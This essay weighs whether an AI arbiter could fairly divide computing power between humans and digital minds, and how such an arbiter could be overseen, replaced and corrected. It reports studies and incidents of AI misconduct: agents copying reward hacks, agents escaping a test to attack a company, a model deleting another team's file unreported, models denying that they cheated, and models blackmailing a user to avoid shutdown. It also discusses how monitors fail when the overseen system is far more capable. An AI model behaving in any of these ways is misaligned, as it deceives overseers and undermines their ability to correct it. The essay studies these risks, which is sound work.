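There are still good reasons for humans to make the first rules. Legislatures regularly protect those who can't vote, including children and animals, and a parliament could decide to be generous to AI systems too. Nobody can yet say with confidence which AI systems have interests, if any do, and giving a system a vote on its own budget would be reckless if it turned out to have none. Humans also built the data centres. But these reasons don't make the rules legitimate to a digital mind that had no part in making them. Maskin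 and Tirole's model also gives some reason for suspicion, because majorities are least reliable when they gain from treating a minority badly.

The mandate could instead come from the consent of both sides, but each party to an arbitration must be legally able to make an agreement and hold others to it. Some legislatures have opposed giving AI systems that status, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against legal personhood for AI. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued for giving some AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue, mainly because systems with something to lose would have less reason to act against humans. An AI would also need roughly those rights, at a minimum, to agree to a valid arbitration clause.

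Digital minds would need representatives too. The companies that run them, though the obvious candidates, are probably the worst, because they own the computing power and sell the minds' work. Sudan's government was a similarly doubtful advocate for Abyei's herders. Courts appoint guardians for children in lawsuits, and in 2017 New Zealand similarly made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one nominated by the Crown and one by the local Māori tribes. Joint appointment is a useful idea, but a digital mind, unlike a river, might be able to say whether its guardians have understood it, and perhaps should choose its own.

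The hardest problem with consent is that a developer could engineer it. Bostrom and Shulman warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) that, for this reason, informed consent may not protect even an AI as capable as a human adult. A company could train its models to be content with a thousandth of what they need, and they would agree to it. The market might also favour copies of whichever mind complained least. Venezuela at least knew in 1897 that it was accepting a bad procedure under pressure. Consent from digital minds would be meaningful only if someone independent could examine how developers had formed those minds' preferences, and no existing arbitration rule provides for that.

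### Which precedent fits

Which of the four human bodies an AI arbiter resembles depends on who instructs it and what it may do.

| Arrangement | Nearest precedent | Where the resemblance fails |
|---|---|---|
| A parliament fixes the shares and the AI applies them | The Bank of England and its inflation target | Digital minds live with the target but can't vote out the people who set it |
| A constitution gives digital minds certain rights and the AI rules on claims | Constitutional courts | Humans wrote the rights, and the AI would interpret the limits of its own power |
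| The AI publishes a proposed division and a parliament accepts or rejects it | Fiscal councils and India's Finance Commission | An Indian state that loses money can protest in public and at elections |
| Both sides agree on a question and on who will answer it | Arbitration panels | Digital minds have no standing, no representatives and perhaps no preferences of their own |

The first arrangement comes closest to the fair official, who needed someone else to define "fair". Its weakness is that humans would supply the definition. The second offers digital minds more protection, since a parliament couldn't reduce their rights with an ordinary budget vote. But it would give a constitutional court's freedom of interpretation to an AI judge that its developers can't fully explain.

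An advisory AI would be the least demanding arrangement. Digital minds wouldn't need legal standing, a parliament would remain responsible for the result, and people could compare several years of proposals before relying on them. But a government that ignored the advice and gave digital minds too little might not lose any votes. Arbitration would have the best claim to bind both sides, but its preconditions are the furthest from being met.

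In a dispute between humans and AIs, a neutral chair for the arbitration panel would be hard to find, since a human would belong to one side and an AI might belong to the other. Each side could appoint an equal number of members, and the chair could be an AI that both sides had tested. They would still have to agree on who should build it.

### Dividing a thousand units of computing power

A narrow remit might reduce these problems, as it did at Kishenganga, where the panel had only to choose a minimum flow. Computing power seems well suited to a similar remit because it is measurable and both people and digital minds want it. Suppose a small community has 1,000 units a year. Ninety people use it for work, medicine and entertainment. Ten digital minds run on it, so for them it is more like food and time than a tool. The arbiter is told to divide the supply equally.

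That instruction can't be followed until somebody decides who counts. If the ten systems have no interests, the humans should get all 1,000 units and can choose whether to run the systems. If the systems count fully, they get 100. A legislature that is unsure could weight each system by the probability that it has interests. At 20%, the ten systems count as two people and get 2/92 of the supply, or about 22 units. This is a sensible hedge, but it is sure to give the systems too little if they have interests or too much if they don't.

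Copies are a bigger problem. Suppose each of the ten minds makes nine copies of itself, so that 100 are running. If every copy counts separately, the digital share rises from 100 units to 526, perhaps in an afternoon. If each family of copies counts once, the share stays at 100, and each copy has to live on a tenth of what its original had. That seems fair on the first day, but after a year of separate work and conversations, the copies may have become different individuals, and the rule would be harder to defend to them.

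Counting every copy also gives digital minds a reason to make more. Suppose a mind needs 4 units a year to run. With x copies and 90 people, an equal share is 1,000/(90 + x) units, so minds can keep copying themselves until x = 160, when each share falls to 4. The humans then have 360 units between them instead of 900. With better hardware, they would have even less. If a mind needed only 1 unit, copying would continue until there were 910 copies, leaving the 90 people with 90 units. Equal division and a right to copy freely can't both last unless the humans are willing to live on whatever a copy needs.

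The parties must also agree on a baseline, meaning what each claimant has before the arbiter starts dividing. It could be nothing, so the arbiter divides the whole supply. It could be what each claimant needs, say 2 units for a person and 4 for a digital mind, with only the remainder divided equally. Or it could be last year's use. If humans used 880 units last year and digital minds used 20, each group might keep that amount and divide only the 100 new units. The table gives the digital minds' total under each rule.

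| Baseline | Each family of copies counts once (10 claimants) | Every copy counts (100 claimants) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 526 |
| Basic needs | 118 | 621 |
| Last year's use | 30 | 73 |

The highest figure is about 20 times the lowest, even though each rule divides something equally among those it counts. An arbiter's intelligence would not help it choose between the rules. The rule in the last row protects whoever was there first, here the humans, and its supporters would call this respect for existing rights. Digital minds might object that they had no say in last year's use.

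Shulman and Bostrom's bargain doesn't work in the example because the supply is fixed. A share of 0.01% would leave 90 people with a tenth of a unit between them. When digital minds can't increase the total, one side can gain only if the other loses, as in most arbitrations.

Once somebody has made these choices, much technical work remains. The arbiter could measure how much power a mind needs, look for copies hidden under other names, move work to hours when demand is low, and cut everyone's allotment proportionally after a power failure. Outside engineers could check all of it. This remit would be about as narrow as that of Australia's Grants Commission. An elected body or an agreement between the parties would already have settled the main shares, as Tucker's fifth criterion requires.

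The arbiter's decisions would still involve some value judgements. An arbiter told to cover basic needs could save 2 units per mind by running each mind at half speed, which roughly halves what it needs. An engineer might record this as an efficiency gain, but the mind would experience only half as much time in a year and might regard that as losing half its life. If the parties had set a limit on copying, the arbiter would also be enforcing a cap on births, even though its instructions mentioned only computing power.

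## Whether an AI arbiter could be overseen and replaced

Overseeing an AI arbiter would require someone able to notice if, for example, it ran digital minds at half speed to save computing power. Legislators can usually tell when a central bank is doing badly, partly because they employ their own economists. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks what would happen if the supervised body were far more capable than its supervisors. Rost argues that political theorists have always assumed, without saying so, that governors and governed have roughly similar minds.

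### Checks that fail together

Rost divides accountability into three parts, following the political scientist Mark Bovens. Transparency means outsiders can see what a body does and why. Answerability means the body has to justify its decisions to somebody, and sanctions are the consequences it faces if it does badly. A central bank, for example, publishes minutes, its governor testifies to legislators, and politicians can choose a different governor when the term ends.

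Human institutions are subject to several checks, and one can fail while the others still work. If a central bank publishes uninformative minutes, legislators can still question the governor and see whether inflation is on target. If each of these three checks misses one serious error in ten, and they fail independently, all three will miss only one serious error in a thousand.

But each check also needs overseers who can judge the work. Published reasons don't help readers who can't follow them, a hearing reveals little if the questioners don't know what to ask, and overseers can't punish a mistake they don't recognise. Rost argues that if an AI were sufficiently more capable than its overseers, the checks would all fail for the same reason. In the example, all three checks might then miss the same one in ten errors, so they would be no better than one check.

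Rost applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited task, a legal procedure for overriding it and regular votes on whether to keep it. Rost also assumes that the authority is trying to do its job. It still fails four of the tests, and would do so however people built it. Rost leaves accountability out of the four because better tools for reading an AI's reasoning might repair it, but concedes that such tools may not fix the joint failure.

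### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, as long as they received written warnings about its limitations. Its developer kept its workings secret, but a statistician could have understood them, so disclosure would have solved the problem. Large AI models are harder to understand. Even their developers can only partly interpret what happens inside them, though better research tools may eventually help. Rost uses "opacity" for both the secrecy and the difficulty of interpretation.

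Complete access to an arbiter's reasoning doesn't help if people can't understand it. A patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, though it is hard work. Rost expects a superintelligent arbiter's reasoning to be beyond any reader, because an arbiter limited to steps people could follow would lose the advantage it was appointed for.

People can sometimes oversee an arbiter whose decisions they couldn't have worked out themselves, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A timetable that fits 90 people and 100 digital minds into the available computing hours might take an enormous search to find, yet a clerk could confirm that everyone received the agreed minimum. But the clerk couldn't check a ruling on how much a year of running at half speed is worth to a digital mind. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without a comprehensible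 justification look arbitrary even when they are correct, which would make losing much harder to accept.

### Is the result built in?

Rost takes the six tests largely from democratic theory, which requires that citizens be able to understand and contest the power over them. An entity defined as beyond human understanding seems bound to fail such tests, so the framework could look rigged. Rost replies that existing institutions would all fail a rigged framework, but their results are mixed. Central banks, for example, largely pass on accountability, while COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy.

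This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to a superintelligence, because no existing case involves so large a gap between overseers and what they oversee. Rost also defines a gap as "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the work well enough to keep the checks going, so the conclusion that oversight fails across a radical gap follows from the definition.

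In a second, better reply, Rost accepts that the framework has democratic commitments and examines what each failure shows about them. The most useful finding is that several safeguards depend on the same ability. Lawmakers could easily miss this if they counted safeguards without checking what each one needs. Whether a particular arbiter has passed the point of failure is a practical question. An arbiter that applies a fixed formula to measured computing power probably hasn't, however clever it is.

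### Testing and replacing a model

Auditors can test an AI on thousands of disputes in an afternoon before it is appointed, whereas nobody can test a central bank governor on thousands of crises. If the AI makes no serious error in 3,000 test disputes, auditors can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 0.1%, provided that the tests resemble real disputes and the AI behaves the same way in both. They can also give it the same case twice with the parties' identities swapped, to see whether it favours humans. Puig and Strezhnev had to compare different arbitrators to look for this kind of bias, but auditors can test the same AI that will decide the real disputes.

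Auditors could study one copy of an AI arbiter while another went on working, and restore an earlier version if an update went wrong. Replacing the arbiter wouldn't require anything like Lisa Cook's dismissal hearing. Replacing software is usually easier than replacing a person, though Rost says that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the decision-maker isn't a person. Caputo notes that people can often, though not always, correct an algorithm in ways that might not be possible with a human.

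The main difficulty is that a model may behave well only in tests. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment so severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying ones in advance. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. If an arbiter can tell a test dispute from a real one, good results in 3,000 tests are weak evidence of how it will rule on real disputes.

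A replacement for a faulty AI arbiter may have the same fault, especially if the same developer trained it in a similar way. Using many copies of one model wouldn't provide the range of experience that the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee bring from their different careers, because every copy would share the model's faults.

### Judging by results

Overseers who can't follow an AI arbiter's reasoning could judge it by its results, as voters judge a central bank by inflation. Rost considers this the most promising way to justify an AI's authority, but sees two obstacles. The arbiter's rulings would change the economy, so it would be hard to say what would have happened without them, a problem economists already have with central banks. A very capable arbiter might also anticipate how people would assess it and influence the measure.

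Suppose a legislature judged an arbiter by the number of complaints. The arbiter could reduce complaints by dividing resources more fairly, but also by giving more to whoever complained loudest, or by favouring the digital minds that never complain. Somebody has to decide whether the measure still reflects what people care about. Rost worries that the arbiter might understand this better than anybody else, and then people would need its help to assess it.

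Rost therefore suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can judge outcomes. People could check, for example, whether an arbiter's supplies arrive on time and meet the agreed minimum, but they could judge its division of resources between humans and digital minds only if the parties had already agreed on a rule for checking it.

### Several systems checking one another

A group of AIs might supply the judgement that human overseers lack. Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need several systems that check each other, which would also prevent one failure from stopping everything. As with the three human checks, the benefit depends on whether the systems fail independently.

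Some evidence suggests that automated oversight may not stop AI systems from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work and could cheat to get past an automated check. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated.

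The habit also carried over to new problems. When given an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar incident outside a planned experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

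These agents had a task to finish and something to gain from a shortcut, whereas a reviewer with no stake in a ruling may have less reason to copy its faults. Still, the results support using models from different developers, keeping them from communicating, and comparing only their final rulings. This would work for a second opinion but not for an appeal, because the reviewer has to read the original decision.

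### What a trained model works for

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials work hard because they want a reputation for ability. An AI has no career in the ordinary sense, but its training may give it a comparable motive. In reinforcement learning, the AI tries many answers, an automated grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The AI may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead of what its developers intended. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

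A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

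The contrast was necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. The first tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones did. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders.

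Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore much more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader valued honesty, and much less honest otherwise. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined a different model, a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one matter of style, the cheating version's choices shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33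 for the original.

The study doesn't show that the models people use today behave like this. It followed one training run of a 2025 model that hadn't been given the safety training that normally comes before release. Extra training on invented documents may also have changed the model in other ways. Most of the tasks were short programming tasks, and none involved dividing anything between parties.

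The most worrying possibility is that an AI arbiter would favour whoever graded it. If human graders scored its practice rulings, a reward-seeking arbiter would learn what humans approve of, and digital minds would have no influence over the scores. Critics of investment arbitration suspect arbitrators of a similar bias towards investors. An official's peers form their opinions over many years and from different points of view, so they are harder to trick into approval than a single automated grader.

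Training could also have an advantage over reputation, which gives officials no reason to allocate resources fairly. A developer could reward an AI directly for fair allocations, if graders could recognise them.

### How often models cheat

Cheating is a more visible sign of the same problem. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

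OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

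Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each did 475 runs and tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of them, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI cautioned that this needn't mean the models intended to deceive anyone. But most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when researchers asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). An arbiter that wouldn't admit to cheating would not be answerable, even to competent overseers.

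These rates don't measure how often an AI arbiter would rule wrongly, because agents in such tests have a goal they can reach by breaking a rule, while an arbiter mostly has to weigh arguments. The rates are also imperfect because researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges to detect cheating, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both can be unreliable. Still, the figures show that the choice of model matters a great deal. More capable models don't necessarily cheat more, since one of the most capable cheated least.

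### How a remit grows

Even an honest arbiter might end up with more power than anyone meant to give it. Rost describes three ways in which this could happen:

1. Legislators see that the arbiter divides computing power well, so they ask it to divide electricity too, and later perhaps housing. Each vote is democratic, but together they leave elected bodies with little to decide.
2. In an emergency the arbiter acts outside its remit, for instance by cutting off factories during a power failure. The action works, and legislators approve it afterwards.
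3. The boundaries are unclear from the start. Computing power depends on electricity, which depends on fuel and water, so an arbiter can nearly always find a connection between its own task and the next one.

Central banks took on new tasks in much the same way after 2008. The pressure to give new tasks to a more capable body would be stronger, because the usual reason for moving a task to a higher body is that lower ones can't do it as well, and this would soon be true of almost every task. Rost suggests constitutional limits against the first route, emergency rules written in advance against the second, and an independent referee for boundary disputes.

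Such limits can be weak even between human institutions. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a proposed law should be left to member states. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to strike, enough to force a review for the first time. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments did not give it enough political support. The Commission could legally have kept the proposal.

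The best reason for a limit may be that people want to govern themselves even if somebody else would do it better, and a record of excellent rulings doesn't refute that preference.

### Switching it off

On paper, each way of taking power back from a central bank or a court has an equivalent for an AI.

| Step | What it would mean for an AI arbiter | What could prevent it in practice |
|---|---|---|
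| Not reappointing | Letting its authorisation lapse on a fixed date | Nobody else is ready to do the work |
| Removing for cause | Replacing the model | Nobody can tell whether the new one has the same fault |
| Overriding one decision | The legislature makes that division itself | People have already spent or promised their shares |
| Rewriting the mandate | Changing its instructions or retraining it | Its behaviour may change too little or in unexpected ways |
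| Abolishing the body | Returning the decisions to people | Those who knew how to make them have left |

The developer's role has no close parallel in the human institutions. A routine software update could in effect appoint a new arbiter without any vote, so a sensible statute would treat each new version as a new appointment.

People may come to depend on an AI arbiter, and so find it hard to remove, long before it could defend itself. Resistance by the AI doesn't seem to be the main obstacle at present. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived users, concludes that agents' observed abilities fall well short of what they would need to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

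Rost argues that a formal power to override is not enough if nobody has the practical capacity to use it. Suppose the community with 1,000 units of computing power has relied on an arbiter for ten years. A hospital has bought equipment expecting to receive 60 units, digital minds have made copies that need 4 units each to run, and the engineers who used to divide the supply have retired. Parliament can lawfully switch the arbiter off, but somebody would have to divide the 1,000 units the next morning, and a mistake could stop the hospital's machines or some of the minds.

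Human institutions create this kind of dependence too, which is partly why Australia's states wanted compensation when the formula for sharing tax revenue changed. But Australia still had officials who could calculate the new shares. A community with an AI arbiter could preserve that ability by paying a small staff to redo some of the arbiter's allocations and to take over completely for a few weeks every year. Contracts could state in advance what happens if the arbiter changes. A legislature under pressure to save would probably cut these measures first, because they cost money and make the allocations slightly worse while the staff are in charge.

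### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that expertise alone can't give anyone a right to decide, and calls the mistake of assuming it can the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to give orders in the patient's kitchen. By the same reasoning, even if an AI arbiter passes every test and people can still replace it, a record of dividing resources wisely is a good reason to ask for its advice, but making its decisions binding requires some other justification.

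The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave expertise a larger role. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people follow the reasons that already apply to them better than their own judgement would. Its ruling then replaces those reasons rather than being added to them. Raz's example was two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator considers the reasons on both sides, so asking for a ruling would be pointless if the two then went back to arguing from the same reasons.

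Raz added an independence condition, which excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is a common example. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) also stresses that authority always covers particular subjects within a particular scope. An arbiter could therefore have authority over the humans but not the digital minds, or over timetables but not the main shares.

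Raz's account suits the technical part of an arbiter's work. If everyone agrees that no one should fall below a minimum, they all have reason to follow whoever can best arrange it. The account is less convincing for dividing the main shares, because the two sides disagree about which reasons apply, and because humans may reasonably think they should help decide the terms on which they live with a new kind of mind. People also need some way to judge whether obeying the arbiter has served them better. Estlund's objection seems stronger for the main shares, though it would be much weaker if both sides had freely agreed to be bound.

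The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in their lives as they please, even if that power is never used. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. An arbiter that had been generous for twenty years would likewise dominate everyone under it if nobody could challenge or correct it.

### Who may correct the arbiter?

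AI researchers call the disposition to accept correction, replacement or shutdown "corrigibility". It is hard to guarantee, because an AI with almost any goal will achieve less of it if somebody switches it off, and so has a reason to resist. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe experiments from the year before in which models from several companies took steps like blackmailing a user to avoid shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, but they show that current training doesn't reliably remove the tendency.

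Rost considers three ways a very capable AI might remain corrigible. It could truly value accepting correction, but giving an AI the right values is the original problem. Its design could make resistance impossible, but nobody has yet demonstrated this for such an AI. Or it could be too weak to resist, which contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people. This third option may still work for a narrow arbiter, because a system that can only read submissions and print a division of resources has few ways to resist.

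Rost also leaves open the possibility that an AI will conclude on its own that it should remain correctable, because people's trust helps it govern well. Something similar has occasionally worked with humans. According to tradition, the Romans gave Cincinnatus a dictator's powers for up to six months in 458 BC to deal with a military emergency, and he resigned after resolving it in sixteen days. But the people around him expected him to resign and could have punished him if he hadn't.

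A perfectly obedient arbiter would satisfy Pettit's test for the humans who controlled it, but not for the digital minds. Suppose it awards them 100 of the 1,000 units, and the government or the company that runs it tells it to cut that to 20. It would comply, and the digital minds would have no more protection than they would without an arbiter. An arbiter that refused all correction would leave both groups at its mercy.

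A partial solution may be to separate correcting the arbiter from dictating its rulings. The arbiter could always accept shutdown, inspection and replacement, but refuse to change an award because one side told it to. Changing its mandate would require an open procedure that included representatives of the digital minds. The distinction is similar to that between giving a central bank a new target and sacking a governor over a vote. The arrangement would still depend on human restraint, since humans own the machines and could ignore the award.

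Humans must not be able to overturn an award by shutting the arbiter down. If the digital minds' share fell to nothing whenever the arbiter was off, humans would gain by switching it off after every ruling they disliked. The last division of resources could instead stay in force while both sides chose a replacement. The side that preferred that division would then have a reason to delay, so the old shares might have to expire after a year and give way to a fallback that neither side likes.
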